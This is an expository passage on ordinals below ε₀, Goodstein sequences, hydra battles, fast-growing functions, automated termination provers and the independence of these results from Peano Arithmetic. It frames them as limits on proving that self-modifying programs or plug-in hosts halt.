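Comparing two ordinals works much like comparing two decimal numbers. Go from left to right to the first term where they differ. The larger exponent wins, and if the exponents are equal, the larger coefficient wins. If one ordinal runs out of terms first, it is the smaller one. For example:

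- ω²·3 + ω·7 is larger than ω²·3 + ω·6 + 1000, because 7 is larger than 6 and the 1000 comes too late to matter.
- ω^ω is larger than ω^100·5 + ω^99, because ω is larger than 100.
- ω^(ω+1) is larger than ω^ω·1000 + ω^5, because ω + 1 is larger than ω.

A descending sequence of ordinals can be as long as we like. After ω, the next member can be any natural number n, however large, but the sequence can then go down at most n more times.

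The proof that every descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is finite uses induction on the height of the tower of exponents. Natural numbers have height 0, ω²·3 + 1 has height 1, and ω^ω has height 2. A smaller ordinal never has a taller tower, so the height never increases along a descending sequence. At height 0, the claim is that every descending sequence of natural numbers ends.

Now suppose that the claim holds up to height h, but that there is an infinite descending sequence at height h + 1. Its leading exponents never increase, because a larger leading exponent would make a larger ordinal. They have height at most h, so they can decrease only finitely often, and from some point on they all equal some β₁. After that point the coefficient of ω^β₁ can't increase either, so it eventually stays the same. Once the leading terms are identical, the remainders after them also form an infinite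 descending sequence, with leading exponents smaller than β₁. The same argument applied to the remainders gives a β₂ smaller than β₁, then a β₃ smaller than β₂, and so on without end. But then β₁, β₂, β₃, … is an infinite descending sequence of height at most h, which contradicts the assumption that the claim holds up to height h.

*A walk with Goodstein* (Fernández-Duque and Weiermann, 2020) proves that there is no infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ω^ω. The proof treats these ordinals as polynomials in a variable ω and never mentions ordinals themselves. It shows, by induction on the degree, that every non-empty set of such polynomials has a least member. The terms of an infinite descending sequence would form a set with no least member.

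### Goodstein sequences

In 1944 the logician Reuben Goodstein used these ordinals to prove something surprising about ordinary whole numbers. It starts from a way of writing numbers called hereditary base notation. To write 266 in hereditary base 2, first write it as a sum of powers of 2, which gives 2^8 + 2^3 + 2. Then do the same with the exponents, and with their exponents, until no number larger than 2 is left:

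266 = 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2

Larger bases also have coefficients, which must be smaller than the base. For example, 34 in hereditary base 3 is 3^3 + 3·2 + 1.

A Goodstein step takes a number written in hereditary base b, replaces every b with b + 1, and then subtracts 1. The base starts at 2 and rises by 1 at each step. Starting from 266, the first step gives 3^(3^(3+1)) + 3^(3+1) + 2, which is about 4·10^38. Dubuque (1995) tabulates the following steps in *Bill Dubuque on the Goodstein Theorem*, and after eight steps the number has about 100 billion digits.

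Small starting numbers behave quite differently. The whole sequence from 3 fits in a table, where the last column shows the ordinal obtained by replacing the base with ω.

| Step | Base | Number | Hereditary notation | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In the second, 3 becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. But this 3 is smaller than the base, which is now 4, so changing the base no longer affects it, and each later step only subtracts 1 until the sequence reaches 0.

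The sequence from 4 also looks harmless at first: 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109. Writing each term in its base shows how long the sequence goes on. In base 3, 26 is 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2. The last digit falls by 1 at each step and reaches 0 at base 5, where the number is 5²·2 + 5·2 = 60. The next step borrows from the middle digit, giving 6²·2 + 6 + 5 = 83, and the last digit then takes five more steps to reach 0, at base 11. In general, if the last digit is 0 at base b, it is b at base b + 1 and reaches 0 again at base 2b + 1. So b + 1 doubles each time the last digit returns to 0, from 6 to 12 to 24 and so on.

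Two doublings of b + 1 use up the middle digit and leave 2·23². The next step borrows from the leading digit and leaves 24² + 23·24 + 23. Using up the last digit takes one doubling, and using up the middle digit takes another 23, which brings b + 1 to 402,653,184. The next step borrows from the leading digit for the last time and leaves 402,653,183 as both the middle and last digits. The last digit again takes one doubling, and the middle digit takes 402,653,183. In total, b + 1 doubles 402,653,210 times from 6, so the number reaches 0 at base 3·2^402,653,211 − 1.

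If we count 4, at base 2, as term 0, the sequence therefore first reaches 0 at term 3·2^402,653,211 − 3, or about 10^121,210,695. Dubuque gives the same formula and counts terms the same way.

### Why every Goodstein sequence reaches 0

Replacing the base by ω everywhere in a number's hereditary notation gives an ordinal in Cantor normal form. For 26 at base 3, for example, it is ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. The proof of Goodstein's theorem rests on how the two parts of a Goodstein step affect this ordinal:

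- Changing the base from b to b + 1 doesn't affect it, because ω stands in the places where the old number has b and the new one has b + 1.
- Subtracting 1 makes it smaller. We compare two numbers in the same hereditary base by the same rule as two ordinals in Cantor normal form, so a smaller number has a smaller ordinal.

So the ordinal decreases at every step while the number is above 0. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, the number must reach 0. This proof takes only a few lines, but PA can't prove the theorem.

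The proof also works if the base jumps from 2 to a million instead of from 2 to 3. Goodstein proved the theorem for any sequence of bases that never decreases. Rathjen explains that this general form is equivalent to the statement that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever.

Termination doesn't depend on the exact notation either. We could write 22 as 2^(2^2) + 2 + 2 + 2 instead of 2^(2^2) + 2^2 + 2, and the next number would then be smaller. Fernández-Duque and Weiermann show that the sequence still reaches 0 even if we choose at each step how to write the current number with addition, multiplication and powers of the base. This is because the standard notation always gives the largest possible result after a change of base, so no other choice can produce a sequence that rises above the standard one. Gjetaj and Weiermann (2026) have constructed a process of this kind for which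 proving that it terminates requires ordinals far beyond ε₀.

### The hydra

Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, turned the same idea into a game. A hydra is a finite tree that grows upwards from a root. A head is a node at the top of a branch, together with the segment that joins it to the node below. At stage n, Hercules cuts off one head. If the head was attached directly to the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the hydra grows n extra copies of the node that held the head, along with everything that still grows from it, beside the original. Hercules wins when only the root is left.

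A hydra's rank is the ordinal of its root. Every head has the ordinal 0. The ordinal of any other node is the sum of the terms ω^α, largest first, where the α are the ordinals of the nodes directly above it. For example, a node with just two heads directly above it has the ordinal ω^0 + ω^0 = 2.

Hirokawa and Middeldorp (2023), in *Hydra Battles and AC Termination*, play a small battle that starts with a single stalk, in which two nodes and then a head stand one above the other on the root. With Kirby and Paris's ordinals it goes like this:

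| After stage | What grows from the root | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a stalk of two nodes and a head | ω^ω |
| 1 | one node with two heads | ω² |
| 2 | three nodes with one head each | ω·3 |
| 3 | two nodes with one head each, and 4 heads | ω·2 + 4 |
| 4 | one node with one head, and 9 heads | ω + 9 |
| 5 | 15 heads | 15 |
| 20 | nothing | 0 |

At stage 3, for instance, Hercules cuts the head off one of the three nodes. The bare node is now a head, and three copies of it grow, which makes four. From stage 6 on, all the heads are attached directly to the root, so nothing grows back.

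The battle would have taken 37 stages instead of 20 if, from stage 4 on, Hercules had always removed the heads on the root first. His next cut higher up would have come at stage 8 and his last at stage 18, leaving 19 heads to remove one at a time. Kirby and Paris show that a bad strategy can delay Hercules's victory but not prevent it.

If the head sat on the root, cutting it off removes a 1 from the root's sum, so the rank goes down. Otherwise, let v be the node on which the head sat and u the node below v. The head contributed 1 to v's ordinal, so cutting it off lowers that ordinal from β + 1 to β, for some β. In u's sum, n + 1 copies of ω^β replace one ω^(β+1). By the comparison rule, ω^(β+1) is larger than ω^β·(n + 1) for every n, so u's ordinal goes down. The node below u then has a smaller exponent in its own sum, so its ordinal goes down too, and so on down to the root.

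Every cut therefore lowers the rank, whichever head Hercules picks, and the battle must end. It can't end while any head is left to cut, so it ends with the bare root.

*Star Games and Hydras* (Endrullis, Klop and Overbeek, 2020) proves the same result without ordinals. It defines a few simple moves on trees and shows that they can imitate any cut, with any number of copies. By Kruskal's tree theorem, every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that fits inside a later one, so an endless battle would too. The moves could then reduce the later tree to the earlier one, forming a cycle, which a separate lemma rules out. Endrullis and colleagues remark that ordinals are still in the background. They also point out that this hydra grows only in width. Their method can't handle Wilfried Buchholz's hydra, which grows in both width and height.

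### What "every strategy" means in arithmetic

A strategy is a function that tells Hercules which head to cut at each stage of any battle. It is an infinite object, which PA can't refer to directly, so Kirby and Paris consider only strategies that a program can compute.

The argument used earlier for the robot that reads a sensor also covers all strategies, computable or not. Hercules has only finitely many heads to choose from at each stage, and the stage number fixes how many copies grow. By König's lemma, "every strategy wins" is therefore equivalent to the Π2 claim "for every hydra there is an N such that every battle is over by stage N".

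This doesn't work if the hydra can grow any number of copies, as in Endrullis and colleagues' version. Even a single node with one head can then turn into arbitrarily many heads, so no N is large enough.

Goodstein's general theorem has the same difficulty because it allows every sequence of bases. Rathjen recounts that the logician Paul Bernays raised this in 1942 when he refereed Goodstein's paper. If the base always increases by 1, the starting number determines the whole sequence, and the claim that every such sequence reaches 0 is an ordinary Π2 claim.

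### Growth and testing

Goodstein sequences and hydras can illustrate self-modification, though neither is a program that edits its own code. In this analogy, the hydra is the text of a program, and Hercules is whatever chooses the next rewrite. Each rewrite deletes a little of the text and pastes in copies of what is left, with more copies every time. The text can grow enormously, but the process stops whichever rewrites are chosen. This depends on a fixed rule under which every permitted rewrite lowers the rank. A program that may rewrite itself in any way could replace its code with an infinite loop.

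The illustration shows that we learn little from watching a process grow. The sequence that starts at 4 rises for roughly the first quarter of its run, then stays at 3·2^402,653,210 − 1 for about another quarter. It falls only in the second half, by 1 at each step. A computer running a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps, and the number would still be rising.

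Testing can't reveal the end of such a run, or a bug that removes the end. Suppose a faulty version of the program stops subtracting 1 after step 10^100. It never reaches 0, yet it agrees with the correct version in every test that anyone could carry out. Computing the ordinals during a test doesn't help, because they go down in both versions for as long as the test lasts. A proof from the code that *every* step lowers the ordinal does distinguish the two, because it works only for the correct version.

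A termination proof may also have little practical value. A program that halts after 10^121,210,695 steps is in practice no more useful than one that never halts. A ranking function with natural numbers as values limits the number of steps, since a process that starts at rank 500 can take at most 500. A starting rank of ω^ω gives no such limit by itself. A builder with a deadline should therefore prove a bound on the running time rather than just termination.

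### What termination tools can do

Computer scientists have tried to automate such proofs, mostly for term rewriting systems. These are lists of rules for replacing one expression by another. With s(x) for the number after x, two rules are enough for addition:

- add(0, y) → y
- add(s(x), y) → s(add(x, y))

A system terminates if no expression allows an infinite sequence of replacements. To prove this, a tool can search for a way to interpret the symbols as functions so that every replacement lowers the expression's value. Here, 0 can stand for 0, s(x) for x + 1, and add(x, y) for 2x + y + 1. The first rule then lowers the value from y + 1 to y, and the second lowers it from 2x + y + 3 to 2x + y + 2.

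Goodstein sequences are too long for the standard versions of this method. One conjecture was that modern tools could handle only systems whose running times are bounded by multiply recursive functions, which Goodstein sequences outgrow. Winkler, Zankl and Middeldorp disproved this in *Beyond Peano Arithmetic* (2013). They encoded the Goodstein step in 13 rules and extended a tool called TTT2 to use ordinals below ε₀ as values.

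Most of the rules only move markers within the expression and leave the ordinal unchanged. The proof therefore ranks each expression by an ordinal and two natural numbers, and the natural numbers go down when the ordinal doesn't. According to Zankl and colleagues, TTT2 turns the search for suitable functions into a logic problem with about 120,000 variables and solves it within nine seconds. This is consistent with PA being unable to prove Goodstein's theorem, because TTT2 assumes that ordinals below ε₀ can't descend forever.

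Hydra battles have been harder to encode correctly. Nachum Dershowitz and Jean-Pierre Jouannaud published a system of five rules in 1990 that contained an error, which Dershowitz and Georg Moser corrected in 2007. Hélène Touzet published a system of eleven rules in 1998, but it describes only hydras of limited height and a single strategy for Hercules. TTT2 proves in 12 seconds that Touzet's system terminates, but it fails on the 1990 system and on one that Buchholz published in 2006.

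An encoding can also be easier to prove terminating because it is wrong. Zankl and colleagues considered a system for the worm battle, a one-dimensional relative of the hydra game, and learned from Lev Beklemishev, who invented the battle, that the system lacked a rule. The tool TTT2 could prove termination by standard techniques without that rule, but needed ordinals once the rule was added. A termination proof for an encoding therefore applies to the original process only if somebody has also shown that the encoding can reproduce every step of that process.

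Hirokawa and Middeldorp provide that part for the full game. Their 14 rules treat the branches at a node as unordered, so the rules can pick out any head and cover every strategy. They prove that each stage of a battle corresponds to a series of replacements, and that every series leading from one stage to the next corresponds to a legal cut. They prove termination by hand, labelling two symbols with the hydra's ordinal.

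An extended version of their paper reports that neither of the two tools in the relevant category of the 2024 Termination Competition could prove that the system terminates, and that TTT2 also failed, even with ordinals. Proofs by hand can also contain errors. Hirokawa and Middeldorp found a critical mistake in a termination proof they had published for the same system in 2022, and they now consider it important to have a computer check the methods they used.

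## Finding how strong a theory the proof needs

TTT2 could handle Goodstein sequences because its designers built in the assumption that ordinals below ε₀ never descend forever. A gate whose theory lacks that assumption may be unable to check the same proof. A builder who has found a termination argument must therefore still work out which theories can carry it out. The builder can look at how fast the program's running time grows, because each theory can prove functions total only up to a certain rate of growth. The builder can also consider what else the theory would prove if it proved the claim. For example, if PA proved Goodstein's theorem, it would also prove its own consistency.

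### The fast-growing hierarchy

Words such as "exponential" are no use for running times like 10^121,210,695. Logicians measure such growth with a family of functions F_α, one for each ordinal α below ε₀, which goes back to Martin Löb and Stanley Wainer. Caicedo (2007), in *Goodstein's function*, defines them by three rules:

- F₀(n) = n + 1.
- To get F_(α+1)(n), start from n and apply F_α n times.
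- If α is a limit, meaning an ordinal such as ω that doesn't come directly after another one, then F_α(n) = F_α[n](n). Here α[n] is the nth member of a fixed sequence of smaller ordinals that climbs to α. For ω it is n, for ω² it is ω·n, and for ω^ω it is ω^n.

(Other authors start the family slightly differently, which makes no difference to the results below.)

F₁(n) adds 1 to n a total of n times, which gives 2n. F₂(n) doubles n a total of n times, which gives n·2^n. F_ω(n) is F_n(n).

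| n | F₀(n) | F₁(n) | F₂(n) | F₃(n) | F_ω(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 3·2^402,653,211 | 3·2^402,653,211 |

For example, F₃(3) is F₂ applied three times starting from 3, which gives 24, then 402,653,184, then the number in the table.

One function eventually outgrows another if it is larger for all but finitely many inputs. For example, F_ω is smaller than F₃ at n = 2 and equal to it at n = 3, but larger from n = 4 on. In general, if α is smaller than β, then F_β eventually outgrows F_α. The next function after F_ω, F_(ω+1), is already hard to picture at n = 2, where it equals F_ω(8), which is F₈(8).

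### Which functions PA proves total

A function is provably total in PA if PA proves that some program for it always halts. Caicedo quotes two results of Wainer's on how fast such functions can grow. PA proves F_α total for every α below ε₀. For every function that PA proves total, some F_α with α below ε₀ eventually outgrows it.

So if a function outgrows every F_α with α below ε₀, PA can't prove it total. The standard example is F_ε₀, which on input n uses an F_α whose index is a tower of ω's that gets taller as n increases. *Slow Reflection* (2016) credits Georg Kreisel, Wainer and Helmut Schwichtenberg with showing that PA doesn't prove F_ε₀ total.

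The same scale also measures weaker theories, which we get by allowing induction only for Σ_k formulas. These formulas begin with "there is" and switch between "there is" and "for all" at most k − 1 times before a routine check. With Σ₁-induction, according to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), the provably total functions are exactly the primitive recursive ones, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before the loop starts. Each of F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on is primitive recursive, but F_ω isn't. Σ₂-induction proves F_α total for every α below ω^ω, and Σ₃-induction does so for every α below ω^(ω^ω). PA has induction for all k, so it proves F_α total for α up to any finite tower of ωs.

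If a program always halts but its running time outgrows every F_α with α below ε₀, PA can't prove that it always halts. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* presents this comparison of growth rates as a general method for finding theorems that PA can't prove.

The test works in only one direction. The earlier program, which loops forever only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 among the first x proofs in PA, runs quickly, yet PA can't prove that it always halts. But if a program's running time stays below some F_α with α below ε₀, PA can prove termination once we add a single true safety axiom stating that deadline. If no such F_α bounds the running time, no true safety axiom is enough.

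The ordinals in a termination proof are not evidence of independence either. We could rank the four-cell program by ω^n instead of n, where n is the number in cell 3. Across all inputs, the ranks would include ω, ω², ω³ and so on, although the program takes only 3n steps. A ranking function shows that a theory is strong enough if the theory can prove that the ranks decrease and that they cannot decrease forever. To show that a theory is too weak, we need a lower bound on the running time or an argument based on consistency.

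### Why Goodstein sequences outgrow PA

The sequence that starts at 4 shows how the functions F_α arise. If b is the current base, b + 1 starts at 3 and doubles, which is F₁, each time the last digit returns to 0. When the middle digit is also 0, b + 1 has doubled three times and reached 24, which is F₂(3). The same process then repeats twice as the leading digit falls to 0, taking b + 1 to F₂(24) = 402,653,184 and then to F₂(402,653,184). This last value is F₃(3), which equals F_ω(3), and the ordinal of the starting number was ω^ω.

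Caicedo proves a formula for every starting number. Write the number as a sum of different powers of 2, from the largest to the smallest, and call the exponents m₁, m₂, …, m_k. Let α₁ be the ordinal we get by writing m₁ in hereditary base 2 and replacing each 2 with ω, and do the same for the other exponents. The sequence then reaches 0 at base

F_α₁(F_α₂(… F_α_k(3) …)) − 1

For 3 = 2^1 + 2^0 this gives F₁(F₀(3)) − 1 = F₁(4) − 1 = 7, which matches the table of that sequence in the previous section. For 266 it gives F_(ω^(ω+1))(F_(ω+1)(6)) − 1.

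The first argument of this kind is in Cichon (1983), *A short proof of two recently discovered independence results*. It uses the Hardy functions H_α, which resemble Goodstein sequences more closely than the functions F_α do. The computation of H_α(n) starts with the ordinal α and a counter at n. If the ordinal comes directly after another one, it goes down by 1 and the counter goes up by 1. If it is a limit, the counter stays the same and the ordinal is replaced with member n + 1 of its sequence, where n is the counter's current value. H_α(n) is the counter's value when the ordinal reaches 0. In a Goodstein sequence, too, the ordinal goes down while the base goes up by 1, and a limit ordinal corresponds to a step that has to borrow from a higher digit. Cichon could therefore calculate the length of a sequence from the ordinal of its starting number. It is easy to convert between the H and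 F functions, since H_(ω^α)(n) = F_α(n + 1) − 1.

Now start from towers of 2s. According to the formula:

- The sequence from 4 reaches 0 at base F_ω(3) − 1.
- The sequence from 16 reaches 0 at base F_(ω^ω)(3) − 1.
- The sequence from 65,536 reaches 0 at base F_(ω^(ω^ω))(3) − 1.

Each extra 2 in the tower adds an ω to the index, and every ordinal below ε₀ lies below one of these towers of ω's. So as the tower of 2s gets taller, the length of the sequence eventually outgrows F_α for every fixed α below ε₀. If PA proved Goodstein's theorem, it would also prove this length function total, because PA can prove that towers of 2s exist. That is impossible by Wainer's result, so PA doesn't prove Goodstein's theorem. PA doesn't refute it either, because the theorem is true.

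Kirby and Paris published this independence theorem in 1982, with a different proof. They constructed a structure in which every axiom of PA holds, but which also contains "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. For one of these additional numbers, c, the Goodstein sequence that starts from a tower of c 2s never reaches 0 in that structure. Every theorem of PA holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem. The construction doesn't cast doubt on the theorem for ordinary numbers.

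Kirby and Paris prove the corresponding result for the hydra using a single bad strategy. Hercules starts at the root and repeatedly climbs to whichever node directly above him has the smallest ordinal, until he reaches a head, which he cuts off. This strategy wins against every hydra, but PA can't prove that it does.

### Gentzen's result

The other route to independence is older than Goodstein's theorem. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used induction up to ε₀ to prove that PA is consistent. Rathjen stresses that little of the proof needs strong assumptions, which this common summary leaves out.

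In the later version that Rathjen describes, Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA. He also gave a routine procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another such proof with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, a program could apply this procedure repeatedly to list an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. So PA is consistent if the following descent principle holds: no primitive recursive function lists an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.

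Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory much weaker than PA, can prove everything except the descent principle. PA can prove all of this too, so a PA proof of the descent principle would give a PA proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no such proof exists unless PA is inconsistent.

PA does prove induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, which Gentzen also showed. The method is to climb one ω at a time. Suppose φ is a property that holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. Let φ′(β) be the claim

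"for every γ, if φ holds of everything below γ, then φ holds of everything below γ + ω^β".

Like φ, φ′ holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones. So if we can use induction up to α on φ′, then φ′(α) holds, and taking γ = 0 shows that φ holds of every ordinal below ω^α. Repeating this argument extends ordinary induction to induction up to ω^ω, then ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

φ′ is more complicated than φ because it adds "for every γ", so each extra ω in the tower requires induction on a more complicated formula. PA has an induction axiom for every formula, but one proof can use only finitely many of them, so this method never yields a single proof for all towers. The previous section proved that ordinals below ε₀ can't descend forever by using induction on the height of the tower. That proof doesn't work in PA, because the claim at each height is about all descending sequences, which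 no single formula of PA can express.

Rathjen also derives the independence of Goodstein's theorem directly from Gentzen's result, without measuring growth. Suppose some primitive recursive function lists an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. The goal is to find a Goodstein sequence that always stays above it. The listed ordinals may have enormous coefficients, but the base in a Goodstein sequence goes up by only 1 at each step, so Rathjen slows the descending sequence down by inserting extra ordinals between its members until no coefficient in the member with index r (counting from 0) is larger than r + 1. Replacing ω with r + 2 in that member then gives a natural number. The Goodstein sequence that starts from the first of these numbers never falls below the later ones, so it never reaches 0.

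PA can carry out this whole construction, so if it proved Goodstein's theorem, it would also prove the descent principle and therefore its own consistency. Rathjen thinks logicians could have found this kind of unprovability proof in the 1940s or 1950s. Goodstein claimed in the first version of his paper that his theorem was unprovable in number theory, but he removed the claim after Bernays's comments.

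### A separate proof for each starting number

PA can't prove Goodstein's theorem, but for each particular starting number it can prove that the sequence reaches 0, without listing all the terms. The starting number 4 corresponds to the ordinal ω^ω, and PA can prove that no sequence of ordinals descends forever from there. The proof for 16 needs the same fact about ω^(ω^ω), and the proof for 65,536 needs it about a tower with one more ω. The proofs become more complicated because taller towers need induction on more complicated formulas.

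Kirby and Paris make this precise for sequences that may start at any base b. For any fixed p, Σ₁-induction is enough to prove that every sequence with a starting number below b^p reaches 0, but it is not enough for all starting numbers below b^b. Σ₂-induction covers those, but not all starting numbers below b^(b^b). Each further level of induction adds one b to the tower of exponents.

A weaker theory can still prove the individual cases by listing runs, but *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (Freund, 2016) shows that it often has no shorter proof. For the Paris-Harrington theorem about groups of n elements, Σ_(n−1)-induction gives short and natural proofs of particular cases. With only Σ_(n−2)-induction and a suitable number of colours, the proof's code number is at least F_ε₀(n − 3) for all large enough n. Freund concedes that "large enough" might be so large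 that the result has no practical significance, but it does show that the complicated induction formulas are more than a convenience.

PA can even prove that it has a proof for every case. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Σ₁-induction is enough to prove "for every n, PA proves that F_ε₀(n) has a value". As with consistency, PA can't use this to prove that F_ε₀(n) has a value for every n.

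### What Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to

Goodstein's theorem is about whole numbers, but it is equivalent to a statement about PA. Taranovsky (2006) states in a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that, over PRA, the theorem holds if and only if PA is 1-consistent.

Recall that PA is 1-consistent if every program run that PA proves to halt really does halt. This also covers claims about all inputs, because a proof that a program halts on every input yields a proof for each one. Goodstein's theorem therefore has the same content as "PA's termination proofs are right". Both directions use arguments from above:

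- Suppose PA's termination proofs are right. PA proves for each starting number that the sequence reaches 0, so every sequence does reach 0.
- Suppose every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Then Rathjen's construction gives the descent principle. According to *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021), Gentzen's techniques prove 1-consistency as well as consistency. Applied to a proof that some run halts when it really goes on forever, the procedure would produce proofs with smaller and smaller ordinals without end, which the descent principle rules out.

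Gentzen's procedure also explains why PA's provably total functions stay below F_ε₀. *Hydras for ω₁* (Arai, 2018) describes how the procedure works on a proof that a number with some checkable property exists. It reduces the proof step by step until such a number can be read off. The ordinal of the proof limits how many steps this takes, and therefore how large the number can be.

The equivalence shows that Goodstein's theorem is stronger than the consistency of PA. Since "PA is consistent" is only a Π1 sentence, a gate that uses PA with this sentence as an extra axiom still can't prove Goodstein's theorem.

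However, the theorem doesn't need much more than PA. PRA together with induction up to ε₀ proves it, and this induction is about Cantor normal forms, which are finite strings of symbols. Caicedo's claim that any proof of the theorem must make explicit use of infinite objects is therefore too strong. Taranovsky notes that ACA also suffices. ACA adds to PA the sets of numbers that arithmetical formulas can define, and allows induction on statements about these sets.

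Ordinary set theory (ZFC) is far stronger than ACA and easily proves Goodstein's theorem. The logics of the main proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle/HOL, can prove it too. (A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs people write in it.) The limit at ε₀ therefore won't stop a builder who verifies a program in one of them. It matters if the gate inside the system uses PA or something weaker, perhaps because its designers wanted a small theory that is easy to trust.

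### Independent processes for stronger theories

A stronger theory can prove that more processes terminate, but it still can't prove this for every process that does. Logicians have found processes like Goodstein's for several theories stronger than PA, usually by writing numbers with functions that grow faster than powers.

*Fast Goodstein Walks* (Fernández-Duque and Weiermann, 2022) uses functions A₂, A₃, A₄ and so on, which turn ordinals below ε₀ into natural numbers. For example, 3 is A₂(ω). One step replaces A₂ with A₃ throughout the expression for the current number and then subtracts 1, and the next does the same with A₃ and A₄. The process always ends, however the numbers are written. Kripke–Platek set theory can't prove this, although it is much stronger than PA and can prove that the functions are total. It omits the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets and weakens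 some of the others, so it doesn't prove that the real line exists as a set.

The theory ID₁, which proves the same arithmetical sentences as Kripke–Platek set theory, extends PA with sets defined by induction, such as the smallest set that contains certain numbers and is closed under certain rules. ID₂ adds a second round of these definitions, which can refer to sets from the first. In *Goodstein at the Second Threshold*, Gjetaj and Weiermann (2026) construct a process from Hardy functions indexed by much larger ordinals. They prove that the process always ends and that ID₂ can't prove this.

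The table gives the ordinal that measures each theory's strength. Roughly, a theory proves induction up to every ordinal smaller than its own, but not up to its own ordinal.

| Theory | Ordinal | Process that always ends, although the theory can't prove it |
|---|---|---|
| PA with only Σ₁-induction | ω^ω | Hydra battles with trees at most 2 segments high |
| PA with only Σ_k-induction | a tower of k + 1 ω's | Hydra battles with trees at most k + 1 segments high |
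| PA | ε₀ | Goodstein sequences and all hydra battles |
| Kripke–Platek set theory, ID₁ | the Bachmann–Howard ordinal, ψ(ε_(Ω+1)) | The process of Fernández-Duque and Weiermann |
| ID₂ | ψ₀ψ₁(ε_(Ω₂+1)) | The process of Gjetaj and Weiermann |

In the last two rows, Ω is the first uncountable ordinal and Ω₂ is a larger one. The ψ functions map uncountable ordinals to smaller ones, which gives names to countable ordinals that no tower of ω's can reach.

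A process's place in this table is hard to guess from its appearance. In *Giant and illusionary giant Goodstein principles*, Weiermann (2020) writes numbers with the Ackermann function, which grows about as fast as F_ω. If each change of base also applies to the numbers in both of the function's main arguments, PA can't prove that the process ends. If it applies to only one of them, PA can prove termination, whichever argument it is. In one of these two cases, termination is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PRA, a much weaker claim than Goodstein's theorem. Weiermann calls the two processes that PA can prove terminate "illusionary giants", because they look stronger than their ordinals show them to be.

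Some of the strongest examples in the literature aren't about programs. Arai's hydra always dies, but a set theory that assumes an uncountable regular ordinal can prove this only for each initial hydra separately, not for all of them at once. No program can compute how this hydra responds to a cut, so the result has no direct bearing on whether a piece of software halts.

### A program for every theory

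For any theory we can write a program that always halts although the theory can't prove it, and we don't need to know the theory's ordinal. Let T be a formal theory that contains PA, for example ZFC or the logic of Lean. The program D does the following on input n:

1. List all proofs in T that are at most n symbols long. There are only finitely many.
2. Keep those that end with a statement of the form "program e halts on every input".
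3. Run each of these programs e on input n until it halts.
4. Return one more than the largest output, or 1 if there were no such programs.

If T is sound for termination claims, every program in step 3 halts, so D halts on every input. Suppose T proves that D halts on every input, with a proof L symbols long. On input L, D finds this proof and runs itself on L, so its output D(L) must be at least D(L) + 1. That is impossible, so T has no such proof.

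The same argument applies to any other program that computes the same function, so T cannot prove the function total. D also outgrows every function that T does prove total. If T proves in L symbols that a program for f always halts, then D(n) is larger than f(n) for every n ≥ L. F_ε₀ likewise outgrows every function that PA proves total.

If T isn't sound for termination claims, it may well prove that D always halts. But then D runs forever on input L, because it either gets stuck on another program or starts a copy of itself on L, which starts another copy on L, and so on. A proof in T that D always halts would therefore show that T contains an error.

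D halts on every input *only* if T is sound for termination claims, so the two statements are equivalent, just as Goodstein's theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA. Suppose T proves that some program e always halts, but e runs forever on input 7. Then T also proves that the program that ignores its input and runs e on 7 always halts. D runs forever on every n large enough for it to find that proof.

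A self-modifying system could easily contain something like D. For example, a host program might accept plug-ins, each with a proof in T that it always halts, and run all of them on every request. If the set of plug-ins is fixed and finite, their proofs combine into a proof in T that the host always answers. But if the host raises a limit on proof length with each request and adds every plug-in whose proof fits within it, the host does what D does, and T can't prove that it always answers.

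The designers can avoid this by accepting plug-ins only with proofs from a weaker theory. Freund notes that for each fixed k, PA proves that any single run halts if Σ_k-induction proves that it halts. PA can therefore prove that a host always answers if all its plug-ins come with proofs that use only Σ_k-induction. The host has to reject plug-ins whose termination proofs need stronger induction, even though PA could prove that each of them halts.

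## Proving the guarantee in a stronger theory

When a system's own theory can't prove that a program halts, a builder can try a stronger theory. For Goodstein sequences, PA needs only a small addition, a reflection principle. PA already has a separate proof of termination for each starting number, and Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that a theory much weaker than PA can prove that all these proofs exist. The reflection principle supplies the step from "PA proves it" to "it is true".

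### Goodstein's theorem in three lines

Let G(n) be the claim that the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0.

1. For every n, PA proves G(n).
2. For every n, if PA proves G(n), then G(n).
3. Therefore, for every n, G(n).

Line 1 is a theorem of weak arithmetic because a program can generate the separate proofs. Given n, it works out the ordinal of n and writes down Gentzen's proof of induction up to that ordinal. Line 2 is the new axiom, and line 3 is Goodstein's theorem. Gadsby shows that line 1 also holds for the hydra game and the Paris–Harrington theorem, so the same argument proves those results too.

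The new axiom is no stronger than necessary. Line 2 follows from line 3, so anyone who accepts Goodstein's theorem on other grounds is already committed to the axiom.

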